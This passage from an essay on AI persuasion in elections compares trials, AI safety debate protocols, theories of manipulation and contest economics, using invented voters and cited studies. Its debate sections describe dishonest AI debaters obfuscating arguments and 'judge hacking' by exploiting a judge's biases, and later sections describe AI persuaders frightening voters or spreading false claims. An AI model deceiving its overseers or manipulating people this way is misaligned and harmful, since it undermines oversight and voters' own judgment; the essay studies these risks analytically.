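Truth could regain its advantage if people had to pay to lie. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) studies a dispute in which the parties can misrepresent evidence, but only by paying to do so. In equilibrium, a party testifies only when the evidence is strongly in its favour, and the two never both testify, so the arbiter can learn something from which party does.

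Parties can also exaggerate what genuine evidence means. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, consider a trial in which everyone has the same evidence and the two sides offer rival interpretations. If the court can always tell which interpretation fits better, both sides end up proposing the best one, because an opponent could beat any exaggeration with something closer to the evidence. If the court makes mistakes, some exaggeration is worthwhile, because a less likely interpretation sometimes wins and brings a larger award when it does. The court's decisions are then biased towards the side with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. The bias shrinks as the court gets better at comparing the two, so even with equally skilled advocates, the outcome depends a lot on the judge's ability.

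### Debate between AI systems

AI safety researchers have applied the adversarial process to advocates much more capable than their judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as two equally capable systems arguing over the answer to a question while a human or a weaker AI tries to work out which is defending the correct one. The purpose is to supervise AI on questions that people cannot answer unaided. If honest arguments win, rewarding the winner should train both systems to be honest.

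Irving, Christiano and Amodei hypothesized that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. A liar has to make every part of a false case look sound, while the opponent needs to find only one part that fails. Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims, far too many for a judge to check. But an honest debater that knows where the flaw is can point to one claim at each level, so after six steps the judge has only one claim to check. In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in the class PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. If the judge instead checked one advocate's proof, it could settle only questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

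In an election, this would make it somewhat harder to get away with lying. If Adler's system told Ruth that Adler had found the money for his fare cut, Brandt's system could ask where it came from, then ask about the largest saving on the list, and keep asking until they reached a line in the auditor's report that Ruth could read for herself. There is some evidence that debate can help human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges' accuracy on unfamiliar questions about science and technology rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. But a debater might win by exploiting the judge's biases, which researchers call judge hacking.

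### Arguments too long to check

Sometimes the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. The AI researcher Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, using an example about prime numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime, but there may be no practical way to find its factors. Suppose the number is the product of two different large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater splits the possible factors below the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false, but neither debater knows which. If the honest debater can challenge only one, it has a 1% chance of choosing the false one.

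In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) respond by changing what the honest side has to do. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims as before. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to pick out the false one. The prover must then challenge one of those probabilities, and the debate moves on to that claim.

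In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the 100 assertions a 99% probability. It then expects one of them to be false, so it can consistently hold that the number is not prime. To show that one of these probabilities was badly wrong, the prover would need to know which range contained the factor, and it doesn't. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator's probability will be off by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of claims, or 1 in 10,000 here. The prover therefore no longer gains an advantage from an argument whose flaw it cannot locate.

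The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. One is stability, which means that the honest side must have an argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities. If a case requires 20 independent claims to all be true, it has a 54% chance of being true when each claim is 97% likely, but only a 36% chance when each is 95% likely. A disagreement of 2 percentage points about each claim would reverse the verdict, and debaters can rarely settle differences that small. The protocol also requires the two systems to have comparable computing power, and the judge to be reliable about the simple claims on which a debate ends.

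Many political arguments are probably unstable in this sense. Whether a fare cut pays for itself may depend on passenger numbers, wages, fuel prices and how many drivers switch to the bus, and small changes in several of these could reverse the answer. Ordinary campaign conversations also lack the protocol's structure, because nothing requires an AI that has made 37 claims to stay on one of them until the other side has tested it.

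### Trials and elections compared

Elections lack most of the features that support the argument for trials and AI debate.

| Feature | Trial | AI debate | Election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing both sides | The judge or jury must | The judge must | Voters may ignore one or both |
| Rules of evidence | The judge can exclude evidence | The designers set the rules | Almost none |
| Cross-examination | Lawyers question the other side's witnesses | Each system can challenge the other | Candidates' debates, but not private AI conversations |
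| Equal time | The judge gives each side a fair opportunity | Each system gets equal turns | Some broadcasting rules, otherwise mostly money |
| Penalties for lying | Perjury charges and professional discipline | Losing the debate, if the judge notices | Few |
| A correct answer | Usually, on questions of fact | Usually | Only for some of the issues |

The duty to hear both sides is probably the most important difference, because none of the other protections can help a voter who listens to only one campaign. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) accepts that a campaigner may give voters reasoned arguments, but notes that the law only stops others from interfering. Even a right to equal television time doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. Fuller adds that we don't condemn a voter who falls asleep during a broadcast as we would a judge who sleeps through the lawyers'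 arguments.

Jurors may have no more reason than voters to be careful, even though each juror has a larger say in the result. An article on the economics website Econlib argues that jurors lose as little as voters do by holding irrational beliefs, because a juror's own wealth doesn't depend on the verdict. The article suggests that courts hide some kinds of evidence from juries partly for this reason. If jurors have no better motives than voters, the reliability of trials must come largely from procedures that elections mostly lack.

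*Decline of the Adversary System* (1980) lists a neutral and passive factfinder among the indispensable parts of the adversarial process. Voters are not neutral and are not expected to be. A court would not let a bus rider serve on the jury in a lawsuit about her own route, but she has the right to vote on that route.

Voters can question an AI persuader themselves, but they usually don't know where its case is weak, and the opponent who does know isn't in the conversation. Penalties for lying also cover less than they do in court. British law makes it an offence to publish certain false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, and in 2010 an election court used this law to overturn Phil Woolas's election to Parliament. It doesn't cover false claims about policy, such as where the money for a fare cut will come from.

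Legislators could make elections more like trials in some of these respects, but most elections would still have no correct answer. Fuller thinks we demand a kind of rationality from courts that we don't demand from voters. One can defend majority rule simply because social order needs broad popular support, whether or not the majority is right. He calls this an "impoverished conception of democracy", but thinks it contains part of the truth. On that view, an election can be legitimate even if the campaign did nothing to help the better case win.

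Fuller also argues that trials are unsuited to what he calls polycentric problems, in which every decision affects the others, as a pull on one strand of a spider's web changes the tension everywhere. His examples include courts setting all the wages and prices in an economy. Choosing a government is a similar problem, because cutting bus fares changes how much money is left for schools, which changes the case for raising taxes. Two advocates cannot reduce all of this to one issue and present their proofs. The comparison with a trial works best for narrower questions that they could argue this way, such as whether the fare cut would close Ruth's bus route.

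### How strong the case is even in court

The philosopher David Luban argues in *The Adversary System Excuse* (1983) that the adversary system is only weakly justified, even for trials. He finds little reason to think it the best way to discover the truth. Advocates uncover facts, but they also try to keep out damaging evidence and make truthful witnesses look unreliable. He concludes that the best reason to keep the system is that it isn't clearly worse than the alternatives and would be disruptive to replace. He doesn't think this is enough to excuse lawyers for doing things for a client that would otherwise be wrong. He makes an exception for criminal defence, where zealous advocacy protects individuals against a much more powerful state.

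Economic theory partly supports his doubts about truth. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against an ideal inquisitor's neutrality and find that neither system is always better. Gentzkow and Kamenica, in *Competition in persuasion*, show that competition between persuaders can increase or reduce the information people get.

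The legal scholar Monroe Freedman defends the system on different grounds in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*. He treats it as the core of a set of constitutional rights that protect human dignity, including the rights to a lawyer, to a jury and to confront hostile witnesses. A defendant facing prison has a claim to a loyal advocate even if a neutral investigation would be slightly more accurate. Freedman also notes that critics such as the former federal judge Marvin Frankel, who proposed significant limits on lawyers' duty of confidentiality, accept that their reforms would require radical changes to the whole system.

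Freedman's reply is persuasive for people on trial, but it justifies protecting the parties to a case, and in an election the parties are the campaigns. It might support a candidate's right to use the best available persuader, but voters are in the jury's position and need a process that helps them judge well. Luban's more modest defence doesn't extend to superhuman persuaders either, because campaigns have only begun to experiment with AI and could still give it up without losing much.

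## The objection that being manipulated by both sides is still being manipulated

The arguments from open debate and from trials both assume that each advocate gives the decision-maker something useful to judge with. If superhuman persuaders work by exploiting weaknesses in voters' judgment, a second one might balance the result without helping anyone to judge. The objection runs as follows:

1. Manipulating a voter wrongs her, because it uses a weakness in her judgment to steer a decision that is hers to make.
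2. The wrong lies in how the manipulator gets her to decide, whichever candidate she ends up choosing.
3. A second manipulator who pushes her the other way also uses a weakness in her judgment. This may return her to where she started, but it doesn't change how either of them moved her.
4. So a voter whom both sides manipulate suffers two wrongs, even if they leave her vote unchanged.
5. Balanced competition can therefore make the campaigns equal without restoring the voter's judgment.

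Two false entries of £500 in opposite directions leave a company's total correct, but its accounts are still false. The objection is that voters pushed in opposite directions have likewise still been manipulated, even if the pushes cancel out. Whether they do cancel out is an empirical question that the objection doesn't depend on.

### Why the harm doesn't depend on the outcome

The first two steps draw support from an account of manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. An influence is hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Manipulators can lie, but they don't have to. A psychiatrist could manipulate people with an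 advertisement containing only his contact details if he showed it to those he suspected of having depression at the times of day when they felt worst.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation damages autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions, in two ways. It can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, and make them act for reasons that aren't their own. A second manipulator might repair the first kind of damage by pushing a voter back towards the candidate she prefers, but can't repair the second, because she would still be acting on reasons she doesn't recognise and might not endorse.

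They reach a similar conclusion about manipulators who mean well. A man whose friend secretly steers him into eating better and working harder is healthier and perhaps richer, but he no longer understands why he acts as he does. The good result doesn't undo the damage to his process of deciding. They connect this to elections because democratic institutions are supposed to register decisions that people have made for themselves.

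However, Susser and colleagues claim that manipulation always does harm, not that it is always wrong. A greater benefit could justify the harm, for instance if manipulating someone were the only way to save his life. Brandt's campaign might use this exception to argue that it frightened a voter only because Adler's campaign had frightened her first. That excuse is weak if accurate information would have calmed her just as well, and stronger if she was too afraid to take any in. Even then, Brandt's campaign would still have harmed her, though with a justification. Step 4 would have to be revised to claim that the voter was harmed twice but perhaps wronged only once.

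*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, makes a more basic challenge by arguing that a person can remain fully autonomous while someone manipulates her, so researchers have to test for a loss of autonomy instead of inferring it from the definition of manipulation. For AI persuasion, they could ask people why they hold their new opinion some weeks after a system changed it, then explain how the system persuaded them and see whether they still endorse the opinion.

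### Two voters with the same vote

Martin and Joyce are two more invented voters in the mayoral election. Both start at 60 on Ruth's scale, where anything above 50 means a vote for Adler. Adler's system shows Martin that the fare cut would save his family £400 a year, and he moves up 12 points. Brandt's system shows him the auditor's figures, and he moves down 12 points when he realises that his father would lose the bus to the hospital.

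Joyce has told both systems that someone once robbed her at a bus stop. Adler's system describes her waiting alone in the dark after Brandt cuts the evening service. Brandt's system describes the late bus filled with men like the one who robbed her, drawn by Adler's cheap fares. She moves up 12 points and then down 12, without learning how likely either scenario is. Martin and Joyce both end at 60 and vote for Adler, so the tally is the same as if neither had talked to a machine.

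The three standards for intact judgment do little to distinguish Martin's vote from Joyce's. Both votes are independent, because both people would have voted for Adler anyway. The votes are equally stable, because the pushes were the same size. Martin knows more than he did, but if Joyce already knew the relevant facts, her vote is informed too.

If the auditor had found that every route could stay open, an honest Brandt system would have had nothing to show Martin, and he would have ended at 72. Joyce would have ended at 60 whatever the auditor found. The margin would therefore depend on the facts about the buses if everyone in the city responded like Martin, but on which system was better at frightening people if everyone responded like Joyce.

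This seems to be a real loss of legitimacy, even though it changes no votes. The losing side has reason to accept an election partly because voters considered the choice and preferred someone else. Martin did, but in Joyce's case Brandt's supporters can say only that the two stories happened to be equally frightening.

The scale measures only Joyce's preference between the candidates, so it may miss another loss. Two fears that push her preference in opposite directions cancel out on the scale, but together they may leave her more afraid. For example, she could finish the campaign with the same vote but no longer take the bus after dark.

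In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Christiano sets out conditions for wrongful manipulation that help explain what is odd about her case. On his account, the manipulator knowingly relies on a flaw in a person's reasoning that she doesn't notice or can't correct. Without the flaw, she would have to decide differently, against the manipulator's purpose. The flaw could be a false premise, a hasty inference, or an emotion such as fear that interferes with her reasoning.

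Without Adler's frightening story, Joyce would have ended at 48 and voted for Brandt. Without Brandt's, she would have ended at 72, further from Brandt. So each campaign meets the conditions on its own. But without either story she would have ended at 60, the same place she ended after hearing both. Anyone who looked only at the combined effect would conclude that nobody had manipulated her, which is a good reason to look at each campaign separately.

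### Equal campaigns and unequal voters

Thomas Christiano's main concern is inequality between citizens. Whether a message manipulates someone depends partly on who receives it, and well-informed people are harder to manipulate. He illustrates this with a simple model of two groups, employers and employees. Employers need to understand law and politics to do their jobs, and they mostly talk to other people who understand these subjects. Employees in the model follow orders, have no union, and learn little about politics from work or friends. They may not know what they are missing, so he doesn't think they are fully responsible for being uninformed.

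Balanced competition gives campaigns equal power to send messages but leaves voters unequal in their power to assess them. If most of the employers respond to persuasion as Martin did and most of the employees as Joyce did, members of both groups have equal votes, but only the employers can reliably use theirs to advance their interests. Thomas Christiano says that having a vote without the understanding to use it well is like having a car without knowing how to use it or where to go. He recommends better schools in poorer areas, stronger unions and more democratic workplaces, along with some rules for platforms and campaign finance. In support, he cites research finding that union members know more about economic issues than non-members in the same jobs.

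He calls his argument "extremely speculative", and he was writing about targeted messages, not conversations. An AI persuader that patiently answers questions could be most useful to people who have nobody else to ask. It could reduce the inequality or exploit it, depending on what it tells them.

The objection can also be made without claiming that Joyce herself was wronged. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that concerns about manipulation have more force against the structure of AI-driven influence than against particular interactions. Pham, Rubel and Castro (2022), in *Social media, emergent manipulation, and political legitimacy*, argue that we can't reduce the moral concerns about political influence campaigns to the campaigns' effects on individuals. On views like these, an electorate whose choices depend on two competing machines could be a problem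 even if no single conversation seriously wronged anyone.

### When people have to compete while they deliberate

Balance might also fail to protect people's judgment over periods much longer than one campaign. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind AI debate, raises this worry in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving our disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He fears that people who have to do both at once will become the sort of people who win, rely on whichever AI is available first, and adopt the ideas that spread best.

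Persuasion is a difficult case because it can involve both learning and manipulation. If Alice and Bob talk to settle a disagreement, they can learn from each other, but each can also select facts and play on the other's fears. The danger of manipulation gives both a reason to become more capable as quickly as possible, even if they have to rely on AI that doesn't share their goals. A summary of the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, posted in the comments, warns against letting a "mix of effective persuasion tools" determine humanity's values. Making the tools equally effective would not resolve this concern, because people's values would still depend on the tools.

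Voters could become dependent in a similar way. Joyce might need her own AI to check what the two campaigns told her, and her opinions would then depend partly on it too. Burtell and Woodside warned in 2023 that if highly persuasive AI became ubiquitous, it could contribute to humans losing control of their own future.

Paul Christiano proposes separating deliberation from competition. AI systems would compete on people's behalf and protect them from the effects while they took their time to decide what they wanted. People could then tell their systems how to use whatever influence they had gained. This is less drastic than pausing competition, but it requires AI that reliably serves its users. Christiano isn't sure there is a clean answer for persuasion. Two people could deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time, or agree not to manipulate each other.

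Separation has serious drawbacks. If Alice and Bob deliberate apart, they can't really learn from each other, which is the benefit Mill expected from open debate. Competition also corrects some mistakes, since a community that reasons badly will usually lose out to one with more accurate views. Paul Christiano finds giving up this check "scary", though he favours separation on balance.

In the comments, Wei Dai, whose earlier writing inspired much of the essay's discussion of persuasion, asks whether people have ever deliberated well without competitive pressure. He points out that the intellectual norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because people adopted them to keep up with rivals. If people reason well only under such pressure, separation looks much more dangerous. Dai guesses that humanity will lose more than half of the future's potential value through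 failures of deliberation. Paul Christiano guesses about 20%, and thinks that competition might prevent about a quarter of that loss.

This remedy does not suit elections well. Two companies' AI systems can compete for customers while their owners think about something else, but campaigns compete for the votes that voters are deliberating about. A city could partly apply it by banning AI persuasion in the last week before an election. The ban would give Joyce time to calm down and Martin time to check the auditor's figures, but neither campaign could use its AI to correct a lie spread that week.

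### Replies that depend on how the AI persuades

The most direct reply is that giving people facts isn't manipulation, so the objection doesn't apply. Research on single conversations supports this, since information worked better than psychological techniques. If that is true of campaigns in general, Brandt's team has no reason to frighten Joyce when it could show her the auditor's figures. Competition would then push both sides to treat voters as they treated Martin, and two persuaders would give voters twice as many reasons to consider.

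The reply works for true claims that persuade people through their content, but not for false claims, which seemed to persuade people about as well in the same research. Thomas Christiano counts it as manipulation if a persuader relies on a premise it knows to be false. But a campaign that never checks its AI's claims may not know which are false, so it might not meet his conditions for manipulation.

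In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) holds that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless, which fits this campaign better. Thomas Christiano rejects the related view that manipulation is indifference to whether someone reaches a belief in a justified way. His counterexample is a person who would have used any means of persuasion but in fact gives an excellent reason. Such a person is manipulative, but it isn't clear that he has manipulated anyone. This seems right about Martin, who received accurate figures, even if Adler's campaign would have frightened him had that worked better. Carelessness more plausibly explains what is wrong with persuading voters with claims that nobody has checked.

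Another reply is that voters know both sides want their votes, so they can discount what each side says. Susser and colleagues themselves say that once people learn that someone is trying to influence them, they take it into account, and the influence is no longer hidden. Thomas Christiano thinks that political persuasion is fully legitimate when persuaders acknowledge that their interests may conflict with the voter's.

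The second persuader may also make it easier for Joyce to discount the first. After hearing two opposite stories about the same fear, she may realise that both campaigns are using it. Brandt's system could even tell her that Adler's was trying to frighten her. Step 3 would then be false in some cases.

Voters do seem wary. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom about ways a campaign might contact them. In both countries, people found outreach more threatening to their autonomy if it was openly persuasive, and also if it came from an AI rather than a human. The paper cites older research in which warning people that a message was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. But the survey respondents were reacting to descriptions, and someone who dislikes the idea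 of AI persuasion might still find a particular conversation convincing.

Knowing that a campaign wants her vote also doesn't tell Joyce how it is trying to get it. Susser and colleagues argue that to neutralise manipulation, people need to know who is behind it, what strategies the manipulators are using and why. Even then, Joyce would have to discount what each system tells her by the right amount. If she ignored everything, the frightening stories wouldn't sway her, but she would also miss the auditor's figures. How well discounting works therefore depends on whether she can recognise the methods, and people can probably recognise a frightening story more easily than a false statistic.

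### Replies that hold however the AI persuades

Human campaigns already exploit people's weaknesses, and few people think this makes every election illegitimate. Thomas Christiano, despite his worries, doubts that algorithms do anything fundamentally different. Voters don't know how professionals design a campaign any more than they know how an algorithm works. Canvassers have long recorded who supports their candidate so they can return to remind those people to vote. He thinks algorithms differ mainly in their amount of data, precision and speed, and adds that someone could use all three to show people opposing views.

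This reply is strong against anyone who claims that a single manipulated vote invalidates an election, but weaker if legitimacy comes in degrees. In that case, the "Daisy" advertisement and Joyce's two conversations may be bad for the same reason, but an AI that moves opinions about twice as far as professional canvassers can do more damage. The reply shows that AI persuasion may not be a new kind of wrong, but it doesn't settle how much manipulation an election can contain and still be legitimate.

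The last reply is that both campaigns wronged Joyce, but that this does not affect legitimacy, whether the AI used facts, fear or lies. Citizens disagree about which arguments are good and which fears are reasonable. If a vote had authority only when the voter had reached it properly, someone would have to examine how people made up their minds, and the losing side could always find voters who had done it badly. Basing authority on fair rules and equal votes avoids this. Joyce's vote counts as much as Martin's, and nobody is entitled to discount it because of the conversations that came before it. Both campaigns had the same tools and followed the same rules, so neither has grounds for complaint.

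Thomas Christiano agrees that equal votes, freedom of expression and the right to stand for office would be enough for complete political equality if everyone were fully informed. Real voters aren't, so he thinks people also have a right to conditions in which they can understand politics well enough to take part effectively. A defender of fair procedure can accept this as a reason to improve schools and still treat the next election's result as binding.

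That position is reasonable when persuaders influence some votes at the margins, but it becomes much less plausible as they get stronger. If the two systems could move every voter as far as they liked, the rules might still be fair and the votes equal, but the election would be a contest between two machines. A coin toss would also give both candidates an equal chance, and few people would say that a city that chose its mayor this way was governing itself. So a fair procedure must leave voters some minimum of judgment. To say how much, the position's defenders would have to look at how voters make up their minds, which they had hoped to avoid.

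## The objection that the better-resourced side wins

A contest between two superhuman persuaders may be less fair than a coin toss, because one campaign will usually have more money, data or staff to put into it. When persuasion is weak, party loyalty and the state of the economy decide most votes, so these extra resources make little difference. If persuasion on both sides becomes strong enough to outweigh those factors, a slight advantage in persuasion could decide the result. The objection applies even if neither system manipulates voters and both give them only accurate information, as long as more information wins more votes.

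### An election as a contest of effort

Economists often study such competitions with a formula that Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to analyse lobbying for government favours. If side A puts in effort *x* and side B puts in effort *y*, A's chance of winning is *x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ). Effort can mean money, conversations or anything else a campaign can increase. The exponent *r* measures how strongly effort affects the result. If *r* is 0, each side has a 50% chance regardless of effort. As *r* grows without limit, the chance that the side with more effort wins approaches 100%.

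Suppose that Adler's campaign makes 55% of the total effort in the mayoral election and Brandt's makes 45%. Adler's chance of winning is 55% if *r* is 1, 65% if *r* is 3, and 88% if *r* is 10.

| Split of effort | *r* = 1 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 53% | 60% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 65% | 88% |
| 67 to 33 | 67% | 89% | over 99% |

Only the ratio between the two efforts matters. If AI let both campaigns hold a hundred times as many conversations for the same money, every figure in the table would stay the same.

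The formula also predicts how much two equal sides will spend. If winning is worth *V* pounds to each, each will keep spending until another pound raises its expected winnings by exactly a pound. When both sides are spending *x*, another pound raises a side's chance of winning by *r*/(4*x*), which is worth *rV*/(4*x*). Setting this equal to 1 gives *x* = *rV*/4. If winning is worth £1 million, each side spends £250,000 when *r* is 1 and £500,000 when *r* is 2. Its chance of winning is 50% either way, so the extra spending gains neither side anything. According to a general result in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), each of two contestants keeps an average of *V*(1/2 − *r*/4) after its spending, which falls to zero when *r* reaches 2.

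When *r* is above 2, spending *rV*/4 would lose money on average, so the formula no longer applies. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014) shows that in any symmetric equilibrium the contestants then choose how much to spend at random from an infinite set of separate amounts. Two equally rich campaigns would have equal chances of winning before they chose their spending, but in a particular election one might spend far more than the other.

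Equal access to money doesn't guarantee equal spending either. If Adler's victory would be worth £2 million to his backers and Brandt's £1 million to hers, then at *r* = 1 Adler's side spends twice as much and wins two-thirds of the time. The candidates' merits don't enter the calculation, so when the stakes are equal, each side has an even chance of winning even if one candidate is much better.

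### What truth and prior opinions can do

The basic formula leaves out voters' own opinions and the truth, but Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contested Persuasion*, derive a version that includes both. Each side turns money and organisation into evidence, and the side with the truth gets more evidence for the same money. The voter takes the ratio of the two amounts of evidence and raises it to a power, which corresponds to *r*. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that people's judgments of brightness and loudness also follow a power law. The voter then combines the result with her prior opinion using Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. She reasons correctly from the evidence she sees but doesn't consider how the campaigns produced it.

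Suppose a voter initially believes, at odds of 3 to 1, that Brandt is the better candidate. Suppose also that evidence is proportional to spending and equally easy to find for both sides. To bring her to even odds, Adler's campaign must spend three times as much as Brandt's if *r* is 1, but only 44% more if *r* is 3 and 12% more if *r* is 10. Her initial opinion protects her less from a difference in spending as effort becomes more decisive. Ruth's vote became less stable for a similar reason when both systems pushed harder.

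Truth gives more lasting protection. If each pound gets Brandt 50% more evidence because her case is true, Adler has to spend 50% more than she does to have an even chance of persuading a voter with no prior opinion, whatever the value of *r*. But if he spends twice as much as she does and *r* is 10, he persuades this voter about 95% of the time. Skaperdas and Vaidya think the size of truth's advantage depends on how well informed voters are and how well the media filter out false claims. If false claims persuade people as well as true ones, as they seemed to in the AI conversations, the advantage could be close to zero.

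In this model, when the two sides have equal resources, money cancels out and only truth, prior opinion and bias affect the outcome. A defender of balanced competition can therefore accept the model and argue that it supports equalising resources. The objection matters most if equal resources are hard to achieve.

### When one side reaches more voters

If two campaigns have equally strong persuaders but unequal reach, and the effects simply add up, the net shift in the electorate's average attitude is the effect per conversation times the difference in the share of voters reached. Suppose Adler's system talks to 60% of voters and Brandt's to 50%. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an immediate effect of 12.9 points and a lasting effect of 1.9 points. With effects of that size, the 10-percentage-point gap in reach would move the average attitude towards Adler by 1.29 points right after the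 conversations, and by 0.19 points once only the lasting effect remained.

Timing can matter even more than reach. The two campaigns could be equally skilled, follow the same rules and each talk to 60% of voters, yet still differ in their influence on polling day. If Brandt's campaign talked to voters months before the election and Adler's did so on the last day, the average attitude would shift by 6.6 points towards Adler.

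The effect of an attitude shift on the vote depends on how many people are near the dividing line, since someone who moves from 20 to 33 on the scale still votes for Brandt. If each point near the middle of the scale held 1% of voters, an average shift of 1.29 points would change about 1.3% of votes. The margin would move by about 2.6 percentage points, because each switched vote takes one from Brandt and gives one to Adler. If most people were firmly committed and each of those points held only 0.2% of voters, the margin would move by about half a percentage point. Some of the people who changed their minds might not vote at all, since the AI's effects on opinions and on actions were almost unrelated in the petition experiments.

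### What unequal television advertising does to elections

Television advertising provides better evidence of how an imbalance affects real votes. American campaigns buy most of it for whole media markets that cover many counties, so similar counties on either side of a market border can see very different numbers of advertisements. Fayette and Shelby, for example, are neighbouring rural counties in Illinois. Fayette gets its television from St Louis, whose stations also serve Missouri, a closely contested state in 2008. In the sixty days before that year's presidential election, stations in the St Louis market aired thousands of presidential advertisements, while those in Shelby's market aired fewer than twenty.

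Spenkuch and Toniatti's *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018) makes thousands of such comparisons for the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. When the average adult saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the difference in their vote shares moved by about half a percentage point in that candidate's favour. Total turnout barely changed, but extra advertising for the Democrat raised turnout among registered Democrats relative to registered Republicans, which could explain most of the effect on the result. The effect was nearly twice as large in counties with fewer college graduates, which supports Thomas Christiano's concern that some groups of voters are more exposed to persuasion than others.

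One more advertisement for the Democrat changed the behaviour of about three in every 10,000 people who might have been won over, and one more for the Republican changed the behaviour of about one. But in 2008 the average adult saw about 45 advertisements for Barack Obama and almost 30 for John McCain. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that cutting Obama's advertising to McCain's level would have narrowed the gap between them by more than half a million votes. Obama would still have won easily, but a shift of that size could decide a closer election.

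Advertising has larger effects in less prominent races. Political scientists compared over 4,500 American races between 2000 and 2018, using both neighbouring counties and all counties with available data. They estimated how much a candidate's vote share rose when their side aired 100 more advertisements than the other side in a media market during the last two months of the campaign.

| Office | Gain in vote share (percentage points) |
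|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 |
| State governor | 0.06–0.09 |
| US House of Representatives | 0.08–0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 |

Voters know less about candidates for lower offices and have weaker opinions of them. The advertisements seemed to work mainly by changing opinions, with no consistent effect on which party's supporters turned out, so the two sets of results differ on the mechanism. In both, the side with more advertising gains votes. A $2 million advantage in a Senate race would add about 10,000 votes, enough to have changed the result in several recent contests. AI persuaders, which work mostly by supplying claims, might also have their largest effects where voters initially know little, as they may in an election for mayor.

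The television figures suggest that *r* has been low in presidential elections. Half a million votes was about 0.4% of those cast in 2008. If two candidates are otherwise level and chance events move the final margin with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, an extra 0.4 points would raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. Obama's side had one and a half times as many advertisements, and Tullock's formula gives 55% for that ratio when *r* is about 0.5. If the same imbalance moved ten times as many votes, the chance of winning would be about 91%, and *r* would be between 5 and 6. So if persuasion grew strong enough compared with everything else that moves votes, money could become decisive without campaigns becoming more unequal.

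### What it costs to get a voter to listen

To be persuaded, a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the second step, since the researchers pay people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

Two survey experiments with over 10,000 participants compared chatbots with videos, including real campaign advertisements. The chatbots changed people's opinions about as much as the videos did. The first experiment measured support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. With both chatbots and videos, support was about 13 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and about 5 points higher five weeks later. The chatbots used Claude models that are now old, and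 typically wrote under 300 words in a whole conversation. The unrestricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments wrote about that much in a single message, which may help explain why it was much more persuasive.

Chen and colleagues then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot. They assumed each conversation would have the same lasting 5-point effect as in the survey, so 20 conversations would win one vote.

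| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| A paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the AI cost about 5 cents per conversation. With unpaid participants recruited on Meta, almost 99% of the money went on getting people to start talking.

Chen and colleagues estimate that YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip cost $100 per vote, more than chatbots, but their assumptions favour chatbots. They assume that advertisements have only 1% of their survey effect in real life, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked, while chatbots keep all of theirs. Using the experts' median guess of 14% would cut the cost of advertisements to about $7 per vote. The $100 figure is probably more realistic, since Spenkuch and Toniatti put the cost of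 television advertising at about $170 per persuaded voter in 2008. But chatbots' effects may also shrink outside surveys, and if they halved, each vote would cost twice as much.

It was also hard to get people to talk to the chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing such advertisements to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. They concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but that this could change as models improved and more people used them.

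### Whether a richer campaign runs out of things to buy

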